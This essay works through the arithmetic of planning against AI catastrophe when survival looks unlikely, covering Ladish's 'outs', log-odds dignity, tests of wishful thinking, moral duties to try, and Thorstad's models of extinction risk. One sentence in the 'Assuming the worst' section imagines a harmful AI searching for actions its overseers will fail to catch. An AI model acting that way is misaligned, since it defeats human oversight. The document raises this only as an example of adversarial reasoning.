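Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's account of the odds for the sake of argument but finds his slogan depressing. He prefers an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safe, so she should work out which cards could still win the game, called her "outs", and play as if she will draw one. (Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* uses the term in the same sense.) If two of the 40 cards left in her deck would win, she can play this way knowing that her chance on the next draw is 5%, without believing that the card is coming.

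Ladish thinks he and Yudkowsky are recommending the same strategy in a different spirit. He warns against assuming that a particular clever scheme will work, and says that people who have no outs (possible paths to success) should look for some instead of settling for the closest thing. But he distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. He expects any workable plan to need several such things to go right, and thinks it is legitimate to work on one even if the others will probably fail.

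If every route to survival requires the same three things, each with an independent 20% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8%. Doubling the chance of any one of them adds another 0.8 points. That is a small gain, but no available plan needs fewer assumptions. Stacked assumptions count against P because Q is available and doesn't need them. A planner who says "this has to work or we are all dead" should therefore check whether it is true, since people are likely to say it about whatever they are already working on.

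Readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that a Magic player knows which cards are in her deck, while nobody has such a list for the real world. An apparent out may not be one, and the outs people can think of may be a small part of those that exist, so a planner can ruin the others without noticing. Suppose P diverts people and money from work that the planner thought useless, which lowers the chance of survival in the likelier scenario from 10% to 5%. P's expected effect falls to 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 percentage points, no better than Q's. One reader added that if one of your outs is that the next few turns will be less bad than you expect, playing a generally sound game is usually better than gambling on one card.

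Desperate plans are the more worrying problem. It is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires a hundred people can do harm through just one of them. If 99 people each add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the hundredth carries out a plan that subtracts 10, the group has done slightly more harm than good. Another reader imagines a hundred people without common leadership playing to their outs and working at cross-purposes.

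Ladish answers that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that the people drawn to them tend to be bad at carrying them out. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. This is limited comfort, since the cult killed people even though it didn't achieve its aims. He also worries that people who hear that every plan will fail stop trying to make good ones, and says a leading alignment researcher told him Yudkowsky's pessimism had hurt their motivation. Nobody has measured either effect. But a planner can reduce the danger of desperate plans without giving up on unlikely ones, by refusing any plan that would do serious harm if its assumption is false. P passes this test if it does nothing in the likelier scenario.

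### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are x = ln(p/(1 − p)). Solving for p gives the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is nearly flat when survival is almost impossible or almost certain and steepest at 50%. Its slope is p × (1 − p), so a small increase d in the log-odds raises the chance of survival by about p × (1 − p) × d.

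| Chance of survival without the push | Gain from raising the log-odds by 0.1 | Gain from doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

A small proportional improvement in the odds raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1%. Coral uses this to explain why she thinks Amber's project can't be saved. She puts the odds against it at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance of success. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

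Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, concludes that people who aren't sure how hard the problem is should work on scenarios where survival is about as likely as not. Those who think disaster is less likely than survival should prepare for scenarios somewhat worse than they expect, and those who think it is more likely should prepare for better ones. Yudkowsky's curve therefore gives pessimists a reason to aim at an optimistic scenario, as long as they don't start to believe it is true.

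But the curve doesn't always make the optimistic scenario the better one to work on, because each scenario's probability also matters. In the opening example, the chance of survival without any plan was 10% in the likelier scenario and 50% in the optimistic one. A small push in the optimistic scenario is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 times its size, while an equal push in the likelier one is worth 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 times its size. The push does more good in the likelier scenario unless the chance of survival there is below about 6.7%. If that chance is 1%, the push does about six times as much good in the optimistic scenario.

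With the original baselines, then, P's lead isn't due to the shape of the curve. P raises survival in the optimistic scenario from 50% to 80%, which quadruples the odds. Quadrupling the odds in the likelier scenario would raise survival there from 10% to 31%. That would add almost 17 points to the overall chance of survival, nearly three times as much as P adds. The case for P depends on nobody knowing how to achieve that improvement. A planner who says that the likelier scenario is on the flat part of the curve should therefore say how flat it is, and should keep looking for ways to greatly improve the odds there.

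The curve also assumes that a person's work gives the same push in every scenario. A reader of Shlegeris's essay replies that if everyone else is already working on the scenarios with a 50% chance of disaster, one should probably work on those with a 90% chance.

Counting log-odds can also lead people to choose the worse plan. Two plans rank the same whether we compare humanity's overall odds of survival or its overall chance of survival, since one rises with the other. But the ranking can change if somebody counts dignity separately in each scenario and then takes the average. Suppose the likelier scenario has a probability of 80% and the optimistic one 20%. Survival is 1% likely in the first and 50% likely in the second, and each doubling of the odds counts as one unit of dignity. Doubling the odds in the likelier scenario then adds 0.8 units on average, while doubling them in the optimistic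 one adds 0.2. But with eight billion people in danger, the first doubling saves about 63 million people in expectation and the second saves 267 million. Someone who counts dignity this way will choose the plan that saves fewer people in expectation.

A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* says that people may still be able to tell that one plan is more dignified than another when every plan seems to leave a 0% chance of survival. Log-odds help them notice these differences, which rounding hides. A planner who has to divide effort between scenarios should convert the log-odds back into lives.

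### Nine wrong guesses about a puzzle

Raymond Arnold, who was developing a workshop on planning, described an informal test in 2024 that bears on whether planners drift from "my plan needs this" to "this is likely". He asked three junior alignment researchers to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Each had to write down a complete plan and give a probability for each step before trying anything in the game.

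Each of them studied the level and concluded that it looked impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They said they wouldn't normally think the assumption likely, but they gave it a probability of about 70%. It was false, and so was the next one, which they also put at about 70%. After three rounds each, all nine assumptions had been false, and one of them had lowered his estimate to 60%.

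If those estimates had been accurate and the guesses independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been about 1 in 38,000. So the three were overconfident, but this test isn't enough to tell by how much. Even if such guesses were right one time in four, nine in a row would be wrong about 8% of the time. The guesses also weren't really independent, since they came from only three people, each of whom kept making the same kind of mistake.

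Arnold ran the exercise again with a group that included more experienced people, several of them rather pessimistic, and they did better. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third gave himself about a 50% chance on each of three attempts. He had expected surprises but was still shaken by how unexpected they were. Arnold didn't assign people to groups at random, so the difference could be due to experience, pessimism, the levels or luck.

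People solving a puzzle also have a legitimate reason to raise the probability of what they need. As one reader of Arnold's account points out, the designer has made sure that there is a solution, so if none exists without X, X must be true. Suppose a player at first thinks X is 10% likely and sees only a 10% chance of having overlooked a solution that works without it. Since the level is solvable, the probability of X rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%. If the chance of having overlooked a solution is really 50%, it rises only to 18%. The three researchers may therefore have overestimated how thoroughly they had searched, without any wishful thinking.

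There is no guarantee that a real catastrophe has a solution. Without that guarantee, a plan's need for X is no evidence for X, and the probability should stay at 10%. Someone who reasons about AI risk as if it were a puzzle level makes the players' error and also one they didn't make, which is to assume a solution exists when nothing guarantees it. Another reader suggests a better test that would mix in some impossible levels and ask people to either solve each level or prove that it has no solution.

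### Does wanting something make people expect it?

Psychologists have tested wishful thinking under more controlled conditions, and the evidence is weaker than most people would guess. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) summarises the pair's earlier analysis of the only 30 experiments they could find. Their analysis excluded studies that merely found a link between hopes and expectations. A voter may both want a candidate to win and expect her to win because she seems capable. To show that the wish causes the expectation, researchers have to change what people want and see whether their forecasts change too.

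In the classic experiment, researchers tell participants what share of a deck of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. They then ask participants to predict whether the next card will be marked. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. The effect is largest when half the cards are marked, and paying people for accuracy doesn't usually reduce it. But the effect disappears when researchers ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Krizan and Windschitl think this is probably because people prefer to guess hopefully when they have to guess.

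If that is right, a planner who has to say "it will come late" or "it will come early" is more prone to wishful thinking than one who has to give a percentage. But with a deck of cards, the experimenter supplies the percentage. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on events such as competitions and stock prices, where people had to form their own estimates, and the results were mixed. Giving percentages also didn't help Arnold's researchers.

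Fear may matter more than hope. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, 60 people saw a striped pattern for a fraction of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. When it tilted in one of those directions, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock. In later experiments, the threat was a loss of money. Participants' answers couldn't prevent the shock or the loss, so they did best by reporting what they saw.

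Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns but only 69.8% of threatening ones. The gap grew when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Much larger rewards for accuracy didn't reduce it in the first three experiments, where people could do little to see the patterns better. In the fourth, where participants could take their time judging which colour of dot was in the majority, larger rewards reduced wishful thinking among those who responded by working harder and becoming more accurate. In the fifth experiment, people showed wishful thinking about losses but not about gains.

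Planners who face a catastrophe have both conditions that strengthened the effect, a threat and ambiguous evidence. Telling them to be more careful probably won't help much unless they can also get better evidence. Still, the effect is far smaller than a drift from 20% to 70%. In the first experiment, half the patterns were shock patterns, and participants' average belief that they had seen one was 48.6%. A planner whose estimate moved by a point or two would still make almost all the same decisions.

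A small bias could become a large one if it affected how people responded to every piece of news. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) asked 900 people which candidate they wanted to win the 2016 American presidential election and which they expected to win, then showed them new evidence. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the result they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they already believed.

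Suppose a planner gives the optimistic scenario a 20% chance, then receives ten equally strong reports, five good and five bad. Each good report should double the odds and each bad one should halve them, so the planner should end at 20%. If the planner gives bad reports only half their proper weight in log-odds, the estimate ends at 59%. The planner will still have moved the estimate in the right direction after every report, and will probably feel quite open-minded.

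People can also bias the information they gather. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants watched a series of televisions and telephones and had to decide which of two kinds of factory they were visiting, one of which was more desirable for them. They needed fewer items, and weaker evidence, to conclude that they were in the desirable kind. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* reports that people who sought out pleasant information formed rosier beliefs and held them more confidently than people whose information was less biased. A planner who reads mainly about successes in the chosen field could become more optimistic and more confident in the same way.

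*Unrealistic comparative optimism*, however, reports an unsuccessful search for a genuinely motivational bias of this kind. The experimenters tried to rule out other explanations of optimism by giving participants all the information they needed for their estimates. So the bias seems to depend on the task, and we shouldn't assume that it affects every planner.

These experiments also don't quite reproduce the planner's position. Participants wanted an outcome, but they hadn't spent years on a plan that depended on it. Krizan and Windschitl exclude events that people can influence, because optimism about those may reflect confidence in one's own efforts. That leaves out much of what a treaty campaigner hopes for. Massey (2011) suggests that experience could teach people to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without reducing their optimism, since extra information also gives them more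 ways to justify the prediction they prefer.

The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the critic's worry. Wishful thinking is common enough that a planner should guard against it, but it isn't so strong or universal that anyone who chooses P must be deceiving themselves.

### Assuming the worst

Some correction for optimism is sensible, as Arnold's nine failures suggest. A planner who expects to be too hopeful can cut the estimated probability by half or three quarters and check whether the plan is still the best option. Plan P is still the best option if the planner halves the probability of the optimistic scenario, but not if they quarter it. Yudkowsky comes close to assuming that everything will go badly when he says that a scheme which at first seems to have a 40% chance in an unfamiliar and hostile field has a 0% chance in real life. But if every estimate of 40% becomes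 zero, so will every lower one, and nobody can compare a plan with a 10% chance to one with a 0.1% chance.

Shlegeris points out that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. One reason is that an opponent is looking for the weak point. If an AI that wants to cause harm is searching for an action its human overseers will fail to catch, they should expect it to find one if it can, even if most actions are harmless.

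A process that picks at random calls for different reasoning. Shlegeris's example is training, which produces one of a vast number of possible AIs but isn't aimed at producing a dangerous one. If half of the AIs it might produce are safe, the chance of a safe result is about 50%, so what matters is how common the dangerous ones are, not whether any exist. He says he confused the two cases himself until shortly before he wrote the essay.

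Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know this is rarely true, because a method that works under that assumption will also work when there is less eavesdropping. The assumption is a tool for solving the problem, not an estimate of how likely eavesdropping is. But one of Shlegeris's readers, who wrote a doctoral thesis on such methods, expects most worst-case assumptions in AI safety to make the problem impossible to solve.

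There may also be many separate ways to fail. If a hundred independent things could go wrong and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Someone can reasonably work on preventing one of these failures while admitting that it will probably never happen.

Finally, people may prepare for a bad scenario because they can make the most difference there, as the logistic curve sometimes implies. Shlegeris thinks they should then say so. If somebody calls their scenario far-fetched, they should agree and explain that they chose it for the effect they could have. An honest defender of P gives the same answer about the optimistic scenario.

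Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, distinguishes the question of when we should believe that things will go badly from the question of when we should work on the scenarios where they do. People who confuse the two can drift towards pessimism as easily as optimism. The engineer who can help only if AGI comes soon has a motive to believe that it will, and the student has a motive to believe that it won't. A critic who tells them both to plan for an early catastrophe should be able to say whether that is a forecast, a precaution or a judgment about where their work would do the most good.

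### Keeping the bet apart from the belief

A planner can estimate the probability of the optimistic scenario before looking for plans that require it, or ask someone whose work doesn't depend on the answer. If the planner says 70% and several such people say 20%, the planner should be able to point to evidence that the others lack, and the fact that nothing can be done otherwise doesn't count as evidence.

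Bensinger's remark about assumptions that people wouldn't have bet on suggests another check. A planner who thinks the optimistic scenario has a 20% chance should be willing to pay almost $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if it comes true, and to sell one for slightly more than $20. A bet on the end of the world is worthless to the winner, so the planner has to bet on earlier signs, such as whether two governments will have begun talks by a certain date. Arnold notes that turning a research plan into predictions to bet on takes effort, and he suspects that most people never do it. He also found that practice with general-knowledge questions quickly made his probabilities more accurate, but the skill didn't carry over well to the subjects he cared about, so planners should track their accuracy on questions from their own field.

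Writing the assumptions down prevents the miscounting that Yudkowsky describes. Each entry needs a date and a probability that takes the earlier entries as given. When the planner adds an entry, multiplying all the probabilities shows whether the plan is still worthwhile. If P starts with one assumption at 20% and later turns out to need another, the second must have a probability above one in three, given the first, for P to stay ahead of Q.

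It also helps planners to decide in advance what would make them give up the plan. P stops being the better choice if the probability of the optimistic scenario falls below 6.7%, or if someone finds a plan worth more than 6 points. A planner who has written down these limits will find it harder to explain away bad news. Arnold puts more trust in researchers who list their basic assumptions and think through what they would do if these were wrong. The planner who chose P could sketch a version of R before anyone else proposes it.

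The planner's other decisions also show whether they still give the optimistic scenario a 20% chance, because that estimate should affect all of them. Someone who works on P but thinks the other scenario is 80% likely will tell new recruits that P will probably fail, and will be glad when other people work on Q. A planner who has begun to believe in the optimistic scenario will tend to leave out the warning and think the people working on Q are wasting their time. The doctor who gives steroids for encephalitis can show that they haven't made this mistake by telling the family that the patient probably has CJD.

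## How much effort is owed when success is unlikely

A planner who honestly keeps the optimistic scenario at 20% may still wonder how hard to work on a plan that will probably achieve nothing. In *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 post, an author whose best guess is a disastrous AI race pursues what would be worth having in the minority of scenarios where humanity survives, and considers the overall chance of survival when deciding how much effort to spend on doing good.

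The author and their spouse sold their shares in OpenAI, mainly because they thought that if they lived to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares would probably be worthless. Suppose a share sells for $100 today, with an 80% chance of rising to $500 just before a catastrophe and a 20% chance of falling to $10 in the optimistic scenario. The owner should sell, even though the average future price is $402, because nobody will get to spend the $500. The author also grew two avocado trees from pits, although such trees usually take about a decade to bear fruit.

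The post calls this hedging and distinguishes it from changing the odds. A hiker facing a 10% chance of rain can hedge by taking an umbrella, or make rain during the hike less likely by moving it to another day. The avocado trees are like the umbrella, since they do nothing to help humanity survive. The author has also tried to change the odds by joining a protest against the AI race, and plan P is an attempt of the same kind.

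The author has been playing a lot of video games too. They explain in the comments that cleaning a park does more good if more people will visit it, so work that benefits people later is worth less if they may not survive to enjoy it. This is true of parks, trees and pensions. If the chance of survival drops from 50% to 5%, a pension loses nine-tenths of its expected value.

Work that changes the odds is different, because its value depends on how much it changes them. On the logistic curve, a small push does the most good when survival is about as likely as not. If the chance of survival drops from 50% to 5%, the push loses about four-fifths of its effect, nearly as large a loss as the pension's. But if the chance drops from 95% to 50%, the push becomes about five times as effective, so bad news can be a reason to work harder.

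Other writers on LessWrong reject any retreat into private life, arguing that if researchers quit with ten years left, nobody will be ready to use a lucky break. An argument for leisure can be sound for one person and still be bad advice for a whole field. Suppose it would take 100 trained researchers to use such a break, and the field has 120. Each can reason that one departure makes no difference, but if 21 leave for that reason, too few will remain.

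These writers don't ask people to exhaust themselves. They tell those who are struggling not to punish themselves with guilt, and they accept that people should save some energy for times when effort would do more good. The disagreement is about how much less time people owe when the odds are poor, which depends on how much they could be morally required to give in the first place.

### When the odds halve

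Most people think we have to help strangers if the sacrifice is small enough. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a shallow pond but would get their clothes muddy. Philosophers disagree about how much more people can be morally required to sacrifice. One simple rule is that a rescuer has to help as long as the sacrifice is no more than a fixed fraction of the expected benefit.

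Suppose that fraction is one twentieth, and that a rescue would give a child 60 more years of life. A rescuer who is sure to succeed must then accept losing up to three years of her own healthy life. Suppose also that the attempt would leave her with an injury as bad as losing half a year.

| Chance of success | Expected benefit to the child | Most the rescuer has to give up | Does she have to accept the injury? |
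|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 years | 2.4 years | Yes |
| 40% | 24 years | 1.2 years | Yes |
| 20% | 12 years | 0.6 years | Yes |
| 10% | 6 years | 0.3 years | No |

Her reason to attempt the rescue is half as strong in each row as in the row above. Her duty stays the same as the chance falls from 80% to 20%, but it is gone by 10% because the threshold is one in six. Someone who says "our chances have halved, so we can ease off" does have a weaker reason to act, but their duty has changed only if halving took their chances below the threshold.

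A weaker reason can also change what the duty is. Suppose another child is drowning nearby with a 50% chance of being saved, and the rescuer can reach only one of them. If the first child's chance falls from 80% to 40%, she still has a duty to attempt a rescue, but she should swim to the second child.

Many duties involve deciding how many hours to work, rather than whether to perform a single act. Suppose the nth hour of work each week adds 1/n as much as the first, and every hour is an equal burden on the worker. If she owes 30 hours when the chance of success is 40%, she owes 15 when it is 20%. In this case the video-game player is right to reduce effort in proportion to the chance of success. But if the project needs someone for exactly 30 hours and fewer would be useless, she owes all 30 until the chance falls below her threshold, and none after that.

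The fixed fraction gives strange results when everyone is in danger. Suppose a career in AI safety has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, which is 800 lives in expectation. If each person would otherwise have 40 more years, the expected benefit is 32,000 years. One twentieth of that is 1,600 years of effort, far longer than anyone lives. Halving the odds would still leave 800 years owed.

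People who think morality can't demand everything will want to cap the total sacrifice. If the cap is equivalent to ten years of a person's life, she owes that full amount until her chance of making the difference drops below about one in 1.6 billion. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, and a career could also do harm. But with so many lives at stake, even a large fall in the chance of success may leave the required sacrifice unchanged.

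It can still change where she should make that sacrifice. If another career would reliably save 500 lives, she should choose AI safety if it would save 800 in expectation, but not if it would save 400. Some pessimists accept this, and think that if the danger is as hard to avert as the gloomiest researchers believe, most people in AI safety can't affect it and should do something else worthwhile.

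### From a duty to save to a duty to try

A critic may object that this puts too much weight on costs and benefits, and that we have a duty to save the people in the likelier scenario regardless. The principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, limits such a duty. If nobody could have saved all ten miners behind the jammed gate, the rescuers had no duty to save all ten, so they didn't violate one by going to gate B.

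The principle excuses people only from what they can't do, though, and people often say "we can't" when they mean "we probably won't manage it". A plan with a 2% chance of success may demand too much effort for the good it is likely to do, but that is a different excuse, and it doesn't hold if the plan takes little effort or if enough lives are at stake.

Being unable to help can also be one's own fault. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a man who promises to meet a friend at six but goes to a film at five, so he can't arrive on time. It would be odd if going to the film cancelled his duty. Defenders of "ought implies can" may answer that he broke his duty when he went to the film, but on either view he owes his friend an apology. Similarly, planners who had years to look for something that would work against an early AGI, and never looked, can't excuse themselves by pointing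 out that no such plan exists.

Perhaps a duty to save becomes a duty to try when success is out of reach. This is appealing because people can try to do things that turn out to be impossible. But if the rescuers know that gate A won't move, pushing at it helps nobody and takes time from gate B. If they think it might move, they have a reason to push, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely it is to move and how many people are behind it. A duty to try therefore doesn't give them a separate reason to choose gate A. (The care and honesty owed to people whom nobody can rescue are a different matter.)

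A token effort can also easily satisfy a duty to try. Yudkowsky observed that someone who wants only to *try* to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket. One critic of his "death with dignity" slogan used this point against him by imagining a mother starving inside a locked vault. A son who wants to have made a creditable attempt can stop once he has made one, while a son who wants her out will keep looking for a way to open the door, even if he knows he will probably fail. The critic thinks the second son is also more likely to find the creditable attempts.

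A duty to search for a plan that works in the likelier scenario is more useful, because people can search before they are able to rescue anyone. Suppose a search takes a tenth of the planner's time and so makes whatever they do afterwards a tenth less effective. If they find plan R, which adds 10 points in the likelier scenario, they can expect 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points. If they find nothing, they go back to P and can expect 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Without the search, they would expect 6. The search is therefore worthwhile if the chance of finding R is above one in three.

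If the search might find a plan that adds 30 points in the likelier scenario, the planner could gain 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 points, and a one-in-27 chance of success is enough to justify searching. So the duty to search can be strong even when the search will almost certainly fail, as long as it might find something much better. The duty weakens as people rule out the most promising ideas, and a planner whose colleagues are already searching may do more good by carrying out P.

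### Does a dangerous future make survival worth less?

So far, we have treated the value of survival as fixed. But people who survive one catastrophe may die in the next, which makes surviving the first less valuable. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, David Thorstad (2023) uses this point to challenge the common view that reducing danger matters more when we face more of it.

His simplest model assumes that each century of human existence has the same value v, that each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. The expected value of the future is therefore

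v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v × (1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

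f × r × v/r = f × v.

The gain from halving the risk r is the same whether r is high or low, because r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the future after survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only 1 point, but the future is worth 50v, so the gain is also 0.5v. A pessimist therefore removes more percentage points of risk by halving it, but gains less from each point because the future is worth less.

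Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, where v is the value of this century. If removing a point is equally hard at both levels, the pessimist therefore has less reason to do it. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of reducing risk more for the optimist than for the pessimist. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%.

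A gain of 0.1v is still enormous, since v is the value of a century of human life. Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction is *astronomically* more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. He allows that some precautions may be worth taking just for the people alive today. The comparison between P and Q also still holds, because it was about present people's chances.

The result does affect how much people owe. Critics object that consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, would make us sacrifice a great deal for the vast number of people who might live later. Thorstad replies that if the risk of extinction is high and stays high, most of those people will probably never exist, so consequentialists should put more of their resources into helping people alive now. He doesn't conclude that they may keep those resources for themselves.

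### Betting that the risk will fall

Pessimists can avoid this result by assuming that the danger is temporary. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, risk is high now because technology has advanced faster than our ability to manage it, but it will drop to a low level if we survive this period.

How much effort is worth making depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend and could then expect a long life, it would make sense to try very hard to survive the weekend. If you had the same chance of dying every day this year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, and it would be better to enjoy the days you had left.

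Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops from r to s for good. The safe future is worth v × (1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v × (1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than f × v. The second is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table shows what a 10% cut is worth if r is 20%.

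| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for the middle figure in the first column, but its formula and its own table give 16.)

Someone who expects a catastrophe this century but appeals to a future of a million years is therefore relying on an optimistic scenario too. Thorstad examines several reasons to believe in it and finds them too weak. One is that humanity might become wiser and more united. But some countries already contain over 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to their governments, and he thinks pessimists need a much bigger change. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but probably not from a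 hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague that travellers could carry. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) disputes this on the grounds that our species, like others, seems more likely to survive if widely spread.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, because he thinks it is too complicated for one paper. For people who worry mainly about AI, that is the most important case. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Matthew Rendall contrasts dangers such as nuclear war, which add up for as long as we are exposed to them, with dangers that come from a single transition. Superintelligence may kill everyone, but if it doesn't, that danger may be over, and a benevolent superintelligence might remove the others. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20v, where v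 is the value of one century.

Rendall would put the chance that something will make humanity's long-term survival secure at 5 or 10%. When a reader asks why not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall says the figure is his subjective judgment. The guess may be sensible, but the value of the whole effort is nearly proportional to it.

Richard Yetter-Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) that pessimists don't need the hypothesis to be probable. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v = 1.7v, which is 17 times what it is worth if the risk never falls. The same reasoning favours P.

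On this argument, cutting risk has a high value only if the *same* scenario contains a dangerous present and a safe future. It is easy to misuse the argument by taking the danger from one scenario and the long future from another. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. The average risk is about 10%, and surviving this century is worth about 500v on average. Multiplying these averages values a 10% cut in this century's risk at 0.1 × 10% × 500v = 5v. This is too high, because the cut is worth 0.1v in each scenario and therefore 0.1v overall.

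In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad replies that nobody is entitled to assume the 1%. The versions of the hypothesis that produce very large values combine strong claims: that the risk this century is 10 to 20%, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. Being able to imagine such a future doesn't give it a 1% chance. In the example above, the possibility of a safe future adds more than 0.1v only if its probability is above one in 1,600. At a probability of one in 100,000, it adds almost nothing.

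Thorstad adds that people can't keep rescuing an argument by giving each doubtful step a small probability, since these probabilities multiply, just as they do for a planner's hopeful assumptions. Yetter-Chappell answers in the comments that his 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that compulsory carols are far less credible than a fall in risk. He seems right about the carols, since people want to survive and will work to reduce the danger, whereas nobody is working to make carols compulsory. But wanting to be safe is weak evidence that people will stay safe for a million years.

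A reader of Yetter-Chappell's essay first objected that a long future requires absurd confidence about distant centuries, then withdrew the objection. The future can be long if extinction risk falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time humanity has already survived, even if it never collapses. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on. The chance of surviving 100 centuries is then about 4%, compared with one in five billion if the risk stays at 20%. The expected length of the future is infinite, but the first million years add only about 31 centuries to it. On that horizon, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 0.8v, where v is the value of one century, which is eight times its worth under constant risk but not astronomical.

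Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and growth, but even the simple version can change what a planner should work on. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% in every later century and a 90% chance of staying at 20%. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 20v, while raising the chance of a safe aftermath from 10% to 11% is worth about 80v. A planner who justifies great sacrifices by the distant future should therefore also ask what would keep people safe after this danger has passed, and may owe more of their effort to that.
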